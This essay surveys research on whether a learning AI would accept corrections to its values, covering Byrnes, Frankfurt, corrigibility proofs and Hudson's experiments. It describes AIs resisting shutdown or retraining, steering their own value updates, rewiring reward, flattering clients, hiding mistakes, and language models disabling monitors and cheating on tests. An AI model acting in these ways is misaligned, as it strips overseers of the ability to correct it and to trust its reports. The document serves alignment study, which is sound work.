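Parental influence may fade partly for reasons specific to humans. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in the 1970s that parents and children have different evolutionary interests. Byrnes infers that children would not have evolved to adopt whatever values their parents liked, because obedient children would often have lost out. A brain-like AI would have no evolutionary history of conflict with its designers, so it might absorb their teaching more readily than a child does, provided some drive rewarded it for doing so.

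An AI's upbringing could also be very unlike any human child's. Its designers might raise it without companions, give it the same lesson a million times or let it meet people only through text. The case of the Romanian adoptees suggests that conclusions from ordinary families can fail in such unusual conditions, and that supplying a missing experience later may not undo the harm.

Seventeen-year-olds may closely share their parents' politics, then leave home and come to hold different views within a few years. An AI might likewise show the values its designers want while they control its surroundings, and change once it is deployed elsewhere. Tests during training could not rule this out unless they included long periods away from the designers' influence.

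Puberty may be the closest human counterpart to correcting an AI's reward function. Byrnes notes that innate drives change as the body matures, so a teenager acquires strong new drives after more than a decade of learning under the old ones. A boy who thinks kissing is disgusting at eight has usually changed his mind by sixteen. His early aversion doesn't prevent the change, and he doesn't have to relearn everything from scratch for the new drive to take effect.

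Puberty, however, mainly adds rewards, and evolution had millions of years to make that change work. Designers correcting a faulty drive would often need to remove a reward that had shaped much of what the AI valued and did. This would be like a man with a long career and many friends suddenly no longer caring what anyone thought of him. Puberty provides little evidence about how many of his other values would survive.

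## Would a reflective agent side with its values or with its reward signals?

A brain-like AI that understood its own learning might be able to accept or prevent an update to its values. An eight-year-old boy who thinks kissing is disgusting can't do much about puberty, but he could face a similar choice if he were offered a pill that would keep his present tastes for life. He might gladly take it, though few adults would think he had chosen well. The AI's choice would depend partly on what it thought of the values it already had.

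### Wanting to want

A heroin addict who hates his addiction wants heroin but also wants not to want it. His desire for heroin is a first-order desire, or a desire about the world, while his wish to lose that desire is a second-order desire, or a desire about one of his own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) compared this unwilling addict with one who never considers which of his desires he would like to act on. Frankfurt called such a person a wanton, a term he also applied to young children and all non-human animals.

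A person can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving so that she can understand her patients, but have no intention of giving in to it. Frankfurt therefore singled out the wish for a particular desire to govern what one does. He thought having such wishes is essential to being a person.

A new brain-like AI would be a wanton, meaning an agent with no opinion about its own values, because it would have no concept of itself. Its designers could change those values and it would not mind. Later it would learn concepts such as "I value honesty". The value function scores whatever the AI thinks about, so it would score that thought too, and a high score would mean that the AI, on reflection, endorses valuing honesty.

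A second-order desire can be worse than the desire it rejects. A soldier may be ashamed of pitying his prisoners, for example, even though the pity is good. Designers therefore can't assume that an AI's opinion of its values will be wiser than the values themselves. Talk of willpower suggests that second-order desires are the better ones, and Norris, in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, places Frankfurt's essay close to an older tradition that ranks reflective wishes above people's animal nature, although Frankfurt mostly avoids its moralising language.

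### Four combinations

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes asks two questions about an AI that is supposed to obey the law. Does it value obeying the law? And does it value the fact that it values obeying the law? He discusses the cases in which the answers differ, and the same reasoning extends to the others:

| Values obeying the law? | Values having that value? | What the AI would try to do | What its designers would want |
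|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Obey the law, and block updates that would weaken this value | To leave it alone, unless they had chosen the wrong value |
| Yes | No | Obey the law for now, and try to stop caring about it | To prevent it from changing itself |
| No | Yes | Break the law when that pays, and try to start caring about it | To let it change itself |
| No | No | Break the law when that pays, and resist learning to care | To correct it before it can resist |

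"No" in the second column means that the AI dislikes the idea of having the value. An AI with no opinion about it would have no reason to interfere.

The AI that obeys the law but dislikes caring about it would be hard to spot, because it would pass every behavioural test until it managed to change itself. Byrnes expects it to try to hack its own code. If the code were secure, it could probably still steer its value updates by choosing what to think about. For example, it could think about the law whenever something went wrong. Suppose the thought of obeying the law starts with a value of +5, each failed task gives a reward of −5, and the learning rate is 0.1. If each failure were attributed entirely to that thought, its value would turn negative after seven failures. People do something similar when they picture diseased lungs every time they want a cigarette.

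An AI could also dislike its second-order desire, then dislike that dislike, and so on. The philosopher Greenspan points out that Frankfurt had to assume clear commitments at some upper level to stop this regress. The regress would probably stop sooner in an AI, because the value function scores only thoughts that the AI actually has.

### Why the two levels usually agree

Byrnes thinks an AI that valued obeying the law would very probably come to value having that value. If it considered what follows from wanting to obey the law, it would mainly conclude that it will obey the law, which it already wants to do. The desire would then gain value as a means to that end, much as asking people about their work gained value by leading to flattery. The same reasoning applies to wanting to have that desire.

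By itself, this doesn't explain why people are often at odds with their own desires. They want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), Byrnes explains most of these conflicts by pride and shame, which he attributes to an innate drive that he calls Approval Reward. In his example, he feels good when he is talking to Zoe and she seems pleased, and bad when she seems displeased. The drive comes to respond even when he only imagines what she would think. His friends can't read his mind, but his reward function can respond to his thoughts, so he feels proud of having desires that they would admire and ashamed of having others.

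Byrnes rejects the idea that urges come from reward signals while considered wishes come from reason. If he is right, an addict who is ashamed of his craving is siding with values he learned from one drive against values he learned from another, rather than with his values against his reward signals.

Frankfurt's examples fit this explanation because, as Greenspan observes, they typically involve impulses that a person disowns as shameful or degrading. But she recalls no conflict about being a smoker herself, apart from the harm that smoking does. She would have been satisfied to drop the habit and keep the desire if that had been just as easy. She could wish to lose the desire without shame, because she was concerned about the ill effects and knew that wanting cigarettes leads to smoking them.

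Byrnes says that pride and shame explain most second-order desires, but not all. An AI could have such desires without any approval drive. For example, an AI that valued finishing repairs and also liked being thanked might notice that seeking thanks slowed its work and, without any help from its designers, try to stop liking thanks.

One reader of Byrnes's post doubted that the idea of approval is precise enough to explain anything. Byrnes applies it even to somebody saving up for a car, who he thinks already feels proud of the plan, and the reader couldn't tell what the theory predicts that its rivals don't. Sociopaths might provide a test. Byrnes believes their approval drive is very weak, so they should have conflicts like the smoker's but few that depend on shame.

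### Judging a change by present or future goals

An agent that can foresee a change in its goals needs some standard for judging the change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed mathematically how much the agent's choice depends on whether it judges by its present goals or by the ones it would have afterwards. In their example, an AI whose task is to win at chess types its moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its goal with one that every situation satisfies perfectly. If it judged the switch by the new goal, it would expect never to fail again, even though it would be throwing away the games it currently aims to win.

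The same difference affects correction. Imagine a repair AI that likes being thanked and expects to do 100 more jobs. It has three options:

- It can keep its goal. It will then earn 90 thanks and really solve 60 problems.
- It can let its designers correct it, so that it values solving problems. It will then earn 70 thanks and solve 95 problems.
- It can rewrite its goal so that every job counts as a success whatever happens. It will then stop working, earn no thanks and solve nothing.

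The scores depend on how the agent judges:

| How the agent judges | Keep the goal | Accept the correction | Be satisfied with anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| By whatever goal it will then have | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| By its present goal, assuming that it will behave as it does now | 90 | 90 | 90 |

An agent resists correction if it judges outcomes by its present goal and foresees how the correction would change its behaviour. An agent that judges outcomes by its future goal would accept the correction if that were the only alternative to its present goal, but it would rather adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies. An agent that overlooks how a new goal would change its behaviour sees no difference between accepting and resisting correction, so it might ruin its goal by accident.

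Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If an agent judges plans by the goals it will have in the future, no plan scores higher than changing its goals so that they are perfectly satisfied. An agent never changes itself in a way that makes it worse at achieving its present goals if it judges plans by those goals, foresees its own future behaviour and plans perfectly. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that such an agent has at least one best plan that involves no self-modification. The newer proof shows that every best plan avoids harmful changes, which is more useful for safety because designers can't choose which of the best plans an agent will follow.

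The agent that judges by future goals prefers goals that are easy to satisfy, so it can resist correction too. If the corrected AI would meet its designers' standard on only 80 of the 100 jobs, this agent would score the correction at 80 and refuse it. Once it had made itself satisfied, it might care only about surviving to stay that way, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anybody switched it off.

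A brain-like AI would probably judge by its present goals, because its present value function scores its plans. Byrnes adds in a footnote to a December 2025 post that it would want to protect its values but not its reward function. An AI that had come to value reward itself would preserve that value, then rewrite the reward function to give unlimited reward. Byrnes also sees no way for past corrections to make an AI accept the next one, since its present values would still guide its plans. If corrections usually helped it get what it wants, it might learn that they do.

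The proof doesn't apply directly to value updates, because Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification. A Q-learner follows the same learning rule however much its values change. But they warn that an agent whose goal changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop itself from exploring, because it usually expects worse results when it explores. Reflection could therefore deprive an AI of both the experiences that would correct it and the ability to learn from them.

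The proof also assumes that an agent's goals never concern its own modifications. Such an agent can want to have or lose a desire only as a means to another goal, as Greenspan wanted to lose her desire for cigarettes. It can't be proud or ashamed of what it wants, so the theorem doesn't cover the second-order desires that Byrnes thinks are most common in people.

### When values and reward signals conflict

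People sometimes side with their values against whatever made them. In Scott Alexander's story, people refuse the missing gene for eating their children, even though they know the aliens who made them intended them to have it.

The story is a poor test of values against drives because parents' drives also favour protecting their children. If the aliens had instead meant humans to enjoy exercise and had left out that gene by mistake, many people would volunteer to receive it. The aliens have the same authority in both versions, but many people already wish they liked exercise, while hardly anyone wants to eat children. An AI might likewise welcome one correction to its reward function and resist another.

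A reader of *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* imagines a sadist whose reward signals conflict with his considered view of cruelty. He feels good whenever he hurts somebody, but he doesn't endorse hurting people, so he avoids it. By avoiding cruelty, he also avoids further rewards for it that could weaken his restraint.

It isn't obvious which of the sadist's reactions to call his values. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* defines values as roughly the yearning people feel when they imagine something, and argues that people mostly can't choose them. By that definition, his attraction to cruelty could count as one of his values, while his restraint might be something other people taught him. The post that prompted the example treats reward as evidence people use to learn what they value. On that view, he could dismiss his pleasure as misleading, as he would ignore a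 thermometer he knew was broken.

A reflective agent could side with its reward signals if it treated reward as evidence about what is worth valuing. It might then welcome a corrected reward function as it would a better thermometer. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the AI wants to find out what is worth valuing and trusts its designers' corrections as evidence. Liking to be thanked, for example, would not give an AI that desire or that trust.

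An AI's values might be its own even though its designers' rewards produced them. People don't choose most of their values either. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon mentions the possibility that a desire belongs to somebody because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, not because she adopted it freely. By that standard, a value that shaped most of an AI's plans would be its own, and the AI would have little reason to give it up merely because of where it came from.

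### Why people welcome changes in their values

People are the best evidence that a reflective agent needn't protect all its present values. They often look back on decades of change in their values and feel they have become wiser, but they can also be suspicious of such change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes mentions radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they become conservative in old age.

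He attributes the welcome to the approval drive. If a woman's friends admire people who keep growing, she will be proud of changing, and that pride gives her no reason to prefer her present desires to new ones. An AI without the drive would normally want to keep the values it had.

Pride can still make some desires last. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines Bob, who loves the taste of wine. Because wine excites him, he comes to admire people who know a lot about it, then takes pride in being one himself. If his palate changed at fifty, he might go on collecting bottles because the people he admired would approve. Byrnes calls this kind of lock-in mild. Wanting to impress a real person next year would be a stronger reason to keep a desire, since it is a goal about the future.

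A cynic would say that people are only making the best of changes they couldn't prevent, and that they approve of their new values because they judge them by those same values. Byrnes jokes about how people describe such changes ("I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed"), and he raises the cynic's objection without settling it.

Asking people whether they want a change before it happens would help to separate endorsement from rationalisation. A short-tempered man who pays for therapy wants to become patient while he is still impatient, so his later approval isn't just a rationalisation. A socialist who becomes a contented banker and calls it growing up may be rationalising, particularly if bankers who become socialists say the same thing. If people would approve afterwards whichever way they changed, their approval is poor evidence that they became wiser.

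Some choices are harder to classify. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* considers someone deciding whether to have a child, who expects parenthood to change her values. Her present values might favour staying childless, while the values she would have as a parent might favour having the child. If she has the child, she may be judging by her future values. Or she may already want to become someone who cares about a child, in which case her present values favour the change.

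The man in therapy is also judging by his present values, which include a wish to be different. People do sometimes welcome changes to their values, then, but this shows that present values can include standards for how to change, not that people accept whatever their future values will be. Byrnes similarly says that people accept changes they consider growth by their present standards, but not those they consider brainwashing.

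Designers could apply the same tests to an AI. Before correcting it, they could describe several possible changes, some of them harmful, and see how its value function scored each one. An AI that rated every change highly would be easy to correct, but it would accept harmful changes just as easily.

### What reflection itself changes

Reflection can also change an agent's values without any correction or new reward, for example by exposing a contradiction. Suppose an AI prefers a frank reply to a tactful one, a tactful reply to a brief one, and a brief reply to a frank one, and will spend a minute rewriting a reply to get one it prefers. After three rewrites it has the same kind of reply it started with and has wasted three minutes, so even an AI that protects its goals has a reason to make these preferences consistent.

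The contradiction doesn't determine which preference the agent should drop. If it stops preferring brief replies to frank ones, it will like frank ones best. If it stops preferring frank replies to tactful ones, it will like tactful ones best, and if it stops preferring tactful replies to brief ones, it will like brief ones best. Designers who wanted frankness might therefore get it or lose it depending on which preference happened to be weakest.

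When desires merely compete for time, Byrnes tentatively expects an AI to keep both, even though an AI that wants X and Y could get more X if it stopped wanting Y, and so might conceivably erase one desire to serve the other. His example is an agent that maximises log(X) + log(Y), which is equivalent to maximising X times Y. If an hour of work produces one unit of either, splitting ten hours equally gives a product of 25, a nine-to-one split gives 9, and spending all ten on one gives 0. The agent as a whole therefore doesn't want to lose either desire. Both desires would be less secure if different situations activated different values, as in shard theory, because the AI might act on one desire to erase the other while the other was inactive.

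Byrnes therefore expects reflection to change little in an AI without an approval drive, except to make it better at getting what it already wants. With the drive, the AI's considered wishes could work against its urges, as they do in people. The resulting changes might be larger than in people, because an AI would have more ways to alter itself.

Two readers' comments suggest that pride could be an unstable guide. One reader felt a strong urge to stop having considered desires after learning that they are roughly whatever would impress one's friends. Another reported replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character, then feeling proud of selfish acts, which they had almost never felt before, and hardly reacting when loved ones died. These are only anecdotes, but an AI that could choose whose approval to imagine might learn to be proud of almost anything.

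Changes in an AI's picture of the world could have larger effects. Byrnes imagines an AI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years and then reads a philosophy book that convinces it that everything is conscious. As it fits its old values to this belief, it stops valuing people above rocks. Such a change might be more disruptive than losing a belief in God. Byrnes quotes the writer Wei Dai, who argued in 2012 that a world of people and matter is not very different from one that also contains gods, whereas a world of microscopic particles is far less familiar. Wanting to preserve its goals gives an AI little protection against such changes, because refusing to improve its understanding of the world would make it worse at achieving those goals.

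### Values that would accept correction

An AI that judges by its present goals will accept a correction if those goals favour accepting it. For instance, an AI that wanted whatever its designers meant it to want would help them undo the damage if they told it that a drive was faulty. Byrnes thinks such an AI is probably possible, but its designers would have to write a reward function that produced this goal, and they could get that function wrong too. If they pressed a reward button whenever the AI seemed to adopt their intentions, it might come to value the button instead of their intentions.

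Pride in accepting correction could also work, but a single moment of it would be enough only if few jobs lay ahead. Over 100 jobs, the repair AI would lose 20 thanks by accepting the correction, so a moment of pride worth 30 thanks would make it agree. Over 1,000 jobs it would lose 200 thanks, and the same moment of pride would be too weak. Pride in the sort of agent it is could grow in effect with the number of jobs, because an AI that had resisted would think worse of itself on every later job. If that were as bad as losing 0.3 thanks a job, and resisting gained it only 0.2, it would accept the correction however many jobs lay ahead.

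A wish to help people in ways they agree to would have a similar effect. Byrnes quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks most people would say that if some creatures really dislike the way we are helping them, we should try something else. An AI with this attitude would take its designers' objections as a reason to change what it is doing. Byrnes attributes the attitude to the approval drive, which nobody yet knows how to write into a reward function. The drive might also work differently in an AI that didn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, among people.

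Byrnes is more hopeful about pride that grows out of something the AI already likes, as Bob's grew out of his taste for wine, than about a desire for one particular person's approval. For example, an AI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire people who find things out and explain them clearly, and then to take pride in its own honesty. This AI would have a reason to tell its designers about a mistaken value it found in itself, though it might still not want them to remove it.

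## What each outcome means for correcting a badly designed drive

Suppose a company builds a brain-like AI to advise small businesses and gives it a drive for human approval. The designers want it to care whether its clients do well, but nobody knows how to detect that in code, so they make the drive respond to smiles, thanks and a warm tone of voice. After a year they notice that the AI praises nearly every business plan it sees. Clients love the AI, but an unusually large number of them go bankrupt.

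In a milder case that has already happened, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o became overly sycophantic because its training favoured user approval. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) cites this case and lists mistakes in specifying a goal among the main reasons for changing it.

The company rewrites the drive to reward the AI if a client is glad, a month later, to have taken its advice, rather than for how pleased the client looks. This is an improvement, but the reward still depends on the client's opinion, which the AI can influence.

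### Repair and damage by the same rule

If drives keep reshaping values, the AI's liking for flattery will fade, as it did in the earlier example of a corrected drive, as long as the AI thinks back to its advice when the client answers.

Now suppose the AI also has a good early value, a dislike of manipulating people, at −5. One day it happens to remind a client of some good news just before asking for her opinion, and she gives it a high rating. If each such success brings a reward of +7 and the learning rate is 0.1, the same update rule that repairs the bad value turns this dislike into a liking on the sixth occasion.

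In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects that an AI that wants immediate approval will become sycophantic, and that one that wants eventual approval will resort to brainwashing. Making the AI take pride in being helpful might not solve these problems, because most people don't find it helpful when somebody keeps telling them they are wrong.

There is some experimental evidence that small flaws matter more as training goes on. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that adds a learned correction to a faulty reward function. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch on the repaired reward functions, for more steps than the repair had taken. Most of the repairs held up, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task the agent got worse when it trained for much longer. The researchers recommend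 stopping after about as many steps as the repair took, which designers of an AI that learns throughout its life couldn't do.

The company might do better with a drive that responds to the AI's thoughts, such as whether it expects the client to benefit. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says he currently believes reward functions that respond only to visible behaviour always produce badly misaligned AI. He thinks only rewards that depend on thoughts might avoid this, though he expects many of those to fail too.

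If early values last, rewriting the drive may do little. The AI might go on flattering people because its values no longer change, or it might give frank advice while the designers are watching so that they leave it alone. But its dislike of manipulation would also last, despite the flaw in the new drive.

| Early values | Later reward signal | If drives keep reshaping values | If early values last |
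|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | The AI stays good | The AI stays good |
| Good | Wrong | Its good values wear away | Its good values survive |
| Bad | Right | It gradually improves | It stays bad |
| Bad | Wrong | It stays bad or goes wrong in a new way, but another rewrite could help | It stays bad, and another rewrite won't help |

One AI can be in several rows at once. The adviser is in the third row for flattery and the second for manipulation.

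If an AI's values keep changing throughout its life, the designers' latest reward function matters most. That is an advantage, because designers presumably know more by the time they write it. But the reward function then has to stay right for as long as the AI runs. If early values last, the first reward function matters most, and it only has to be right while those values form. A drive that works well for a year and fails in the tenth, when some new technology appears, might then do no harm.

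Designers could also make some rules permanent from the start. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare building a rule of conduct into an AI with letting the AI learn it. Later experience can't undo a built-in prohibition, even a mistaken one. They conclude that the choice depends on how much harm a violation would do and how confidently designers can specify the right conduct in advance.

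### Changing desires at once

Byrnes has suggested a way to change an AI's desires without waiting for value updates. The AI would have a separate critic for each drive, and a short piece of readable code would combine their scores, perhaps as a weighted average. The designers could then change the weights whenever they liked.

Suppose the adviser has a drive for accuracy as well as one for approval. It is considering two replies to a client with a hopeless plan:

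| Reply | Approval critic | Accuracy critic | Score with weights of 70% and 30% | Score with weights of 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise the plan | 9 | −3 | 5.4 | −1.8 |
| Explain what is wrong with it | −2 | 8 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

With the new weights, the AI immediately prefers the frank reply, although neither critic has learned anything new. Similarly, when people feel sick, even the idea of planning to eat cake becomes unpleasant. The rats that rushed to the salt lever also changed their behaviour without relearning, but their bodily needs seemed to affect only choices close to the reward. If each of the AI's critics predicted rewards far into the future, new weights could change its long-term plans too.

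This method would work even if the critics had stopped learning, so it could help with early values that last only because nothing updates them. But designers can only raise the weight of a drive that already has a trained critic. If the company had never thought of an accuracy drive, it would have to write one and wait for the drive's critic to learn. It could prepare by training critics for several possible drives and giving those drives no weight until it needed them.

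Turning down a drive also weakens the good values that depend on it. The adviser may keep its promises partly because people approve of that. Byrnes thinks wanting real people's approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones.

He compares the weights to a car's steering wheel, which is safe only if the car responds immediately. But telling what an AI is trying to do is much harder than seeing the road. He admits he has no good plan for using this feature.

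A reader asked Byrnes whether the AI would leave the weights alone. The reader suggested that it might know a change would spoil its plans but not mind, because its value function had no experience of such changes, much as Carol can know about cocaine without wanting it. The reader then rejected this idea, because an AI playing a video game will avoid an enemy it has never met if it values winning and can see that the enemy would stop it. Likewise, the adviser only has to value praise and foresee that the new weights would bring less of it. It might welcome a change that made it better at winning praise, but it would try to prevent most others. Byrnes agreed that, other things being equal, an AI with goals about the future would want control of the switch.

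### The handoff

Whether fast or slow, a correction works only if the AI can't interfere with it or doesn't want to. Byrnes's "handoff" is the shift from relying on the first condition to relying on the second as the AI becomes more capable. To meet the second condition, the AI has to understand and endorse the way its designers update its values, not just obey them. Byrnes deliberately leaves out the possibility of making interference impossible even for a very capable AI, which he says would be lovely but doesn't seem realistic.

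For the handoff to succeed, the AI must start wanting correction before it can prevent correction. It can't want correction until it has a concept of being corrected, and the same concept allows it to see corrections as obstacles. The designers therefore have to instil this desire after the AI begins to understand its training but before it can do much to resist it. Nobody knows how long that period would last, but it could be short if the AI were improving quickly.

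The wish also has to be genuine. An AI that can't resist will go along with every correction, so its early behaviour doesn't show whether it minds. The approval drive makes its attitude even harder to judge, because designers look pleased when the AI takes a correction well, and it learns to do so while they are looking.

If drives keep reshaping the AI's values, at least one drive must support its wish to be corrected for as long as it learns, or the other drives may gradually eliminate that wish. If early values last, the AI must come to want correction before a conflicting value becomes established. The adviser, for example, may have learned to like praise long before it understood what a correction was.

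Designers also need to find their mistakes in time, or at least have an AI that will still let them fix mistakes they find later. Programmers would fix the boat in the video game by editing the reward function and retraining, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". This works only while mistakes are visible. The adviser could hide its mistakes without any plan to deceive, because it has learned to please the people who judge its work.

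The curiosity drive raises a similar problem of timing. Byrnes thinks designers could probably switch it off once the AI was intelligent enough, and that doing so would eventually make the AI more capable. Leaving it on could be dangerous, because an AI curious enough about the digits of pi might want to cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. But designers may have to learn by trial and error how late is too late to switch it off, using AIs that might be trying to deceive them, and Byrnes has no great answer to this.

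### Corrigibility as a goal of design

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) made willingness to accept correction a design goal in its own right. They defined a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least tells its programmers about them, and makes sure that any new AI it builds is corrigible too.

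They wanted an AI with no incentive to resist correction, rather than one that has the incentive but can't act on it. They point out that if a toaster's design would burn the bread, nobody fixes it by adding a refrigerator to compete with the heating coil. For the same reason, they expect little from penalties for deception, since an AI that still had a reason to mislead people would look for ways to do it that the penalty didn't cover.

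They also doubt that making an AI uncertain about what people want would be enough. Their example, which is close to the approval drive, is an AI that aims to give people as much inner satisfaction as possible. Its programmers assume that they can stop it by showing that they are dissatisfied. Instead, the AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would resist being switched off because then it could no longer drug them.

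Even a simple shutdown button can give an AI a reason to influence whether people press it. Suppose the adviser expects 100 units of value if it keeps running. If shutting down on request is worth 60 to it, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by behaving badly. The obvious solution, called utility indifference, is to make shutdown worth exactly what the AI would expect if nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues prove that an AI built this way acts as if nobody will ever press the button.

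That causes new problems. The AI wouldn't give up even a tiny amount of value to make sure that the machines it built would obey the button too. It might also arrange its own shutdown whenever it had bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the AI only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the AI's expected value if nobody presses the button would be 10. After tails, it would receive that same 10 as compensation. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still wide open.

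*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises total reward meet all five of the 2015 paper's criteria in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can, among other things, switch itself off and get no further reward, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. A brain-like AI might escape this result, since its learned values needn't match its reward function. But the theorem becomes more relevant as value updates bring the two closer together.

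Hudson's method changes what the agent maximises. It lets the agent refuse updates without giving anything up, so the agent has no reason to prevent them by any means that would require a sacrifice. It then rewards each choice as if the agent had refused, even if it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward when it chooses, before the choice has any effect, and maximises only the reward for the current choice.

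Suppose a robot gets 10 for reaching a target, but has to cross a square that triggers a shutdown request half the time. A detour to disable the square costs 1:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value under Hudson's version |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the square and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
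| Disable the square and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now prefers to go straight to the target and accept a request if one comes. Hudson proves that the change does not reduce performance until somebody requests an update. In a small simulated world like this one, agents trained this way usually did what the designers wanted, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In a second test, an agent had to accept a new goal, picking only ripe fruit instead of all fruit. Hudson's version came closest to the intended behaviour, although an agent given a large reward for accepting updates did about as well.

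Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1 per cent with the new one. They still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases, so accepting correction didn't make them honest.

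Hudson acknowledges that an AI could do serious damage before anybody asked it to change. The method would be harder to apply to a brain-like AI, because designers would write its reward function rather than its goals, and it might learn to value looking obedient rather than being obedient. Hudson expects training on these rewards to encourage corrigible behaviour even in an agent that doesn't neatly pursue a goal, since resisting never brings more reward. However, the experiments didn't involve brain-like AI.

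Some philosophers think the danger of resistance is overstated. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals and still conflict with its goals as a whole, which might include respect for what people want. He discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably protect itself from its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, which wouldn't hold for an AI that was ashamed of tampering. Thorstad also argues that the proposed solutions make AI perform much worse, a loss of performance that Hudson's method is meant to avoid.

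It is also unclear whether anyone can define corrigibility precisely. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes points out that people's goals are partly undecided and open to influence, which makes it very hard in principle to separate good advice from manipulation. The adviser might accept every correction its designers made, yet persuade them not to rewrite the drive, perhaps by telling them that nervous clients need encouragement, which is sometimes true. A better shutdown button wouldn't help, because the designers wouldn't want to use it.

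Paul Christiano is more hopeful. He thinks corrigibility may correct its own errors, so that a roughly corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) compares this view with the difficulties that Soares and colleagues found and reports that no result yet settles the question. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's argument applies to brain-like AI. In January 2026 he still thought it was probably a good idea to aim for an AI that wants people to stay in control. By July he thought that Christiano's kind of helpful assistant would be a worse goal, and harder to achieve, than an AI that takes pride in finding the truth and telling people about it.

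### Reversing a reward in small agents

Researchers can already study part of this problem in small agents. They could reward agents for an action, reverse the reward after different amounts of training, and count how many more experiences the agents need before they start to dislike the action. The results should depend on how the agents learn.

Suppose an action starts with a value of 0 and brings +10 each time until the reversal, then −10 each time. Its value turns negative on the following occasion after the reversal:

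| Experiences before the reversal | Learning rate fixed at 0.1 | Value is the average of all past rewards | Learning rate of 0.1, but updates stop after 50 experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5th | 11th | 5th |
| 100 | 7th | 101st | Never |
| 1,000 | 7th | 1,001st | Never |

In the first case, extra training soon stops making a difference. In the second, a mistake takes about as long to undo as it took to learn. In the third, the drive has to be corrected before a deadline.

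The model in *Alignment by Socialization* resembles the second case. Its agents choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, and they learn from how often each choice has been rewarded. If they first learn to obey the rule and then train in a setting where only finishing the task is rewarded, the amount of later experience needed to undo the early training grows in proportion to its depth. Limited memory weakens this effect because the agents forget their early training.

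The agent may start breaking the rule long before its main tendency changes. Suppose it begins with one imaginary success for each choice and is then rewarded 99 times for following the rule. It would break the rule about 1 per cent of the time. Ten rewards for breaking it would raise that to about 10 per cent, though reaching 50 per cent would take 99 such rewards in total. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, and the results suggest that what a network is trained to predict and how much experience it retains affect how well such lessons last.

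In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested a conventional agent and two versions of a newer learning method on simple games that changed partway through training. Scores ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for the best possible play. After Luo reversed the sign of the rewards, all three agents ended close to 1. The conventional agent adapted less well when Luo instead reversed what the agents saw, reaching only 0.33, while both versions of the newer method still scored 0.99 or more.

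Stored experiences also affected the results. In one game, the newer method seemed to adapt faster than an older one that learns partly by replaying its past experiences, but the older method did better when Luo gave both the same amount of memory or cleared the memory at the switch. Designers who rewrite a drive should therefore check whether the AI is replaying memories that still carry the old rewards. If it is, it will keep learning from the mistake, and they may need to delete those memories or recalculate the rewards with the new code.

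*Reward Inflation* (2026) rewarded a simulated runner for running forwards for a million training steps, then for running backwards instead. Agents trained with a technique called reward inflation recovered faster than ordinary ones, though the two groups performed similarly later on. Each group had only eight runs, and the statistical evidence was modest. Running backwards is also a new skill, so slow recovery doesn't show that an agent still values running forwards. A cleaner test would first train agents to do both equally well, then reward only one.

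These results suggest that simple agents do change when their rewards change, as lifelong reshaping predicts. But the agents had no information that anyone might edit their rewards, so the experiments couldn't test goal preservation. Researchers could combine the reversal with a button like the one in Hudson's simulated world, which blocks updates but carries a small penalty. If agents with longer early training changed more slowly even without a button, their values would be getting harder to change. If they changed readily without the button but pressed it more and more often when it was available, despite the penalty, they would be learning to protect their values.

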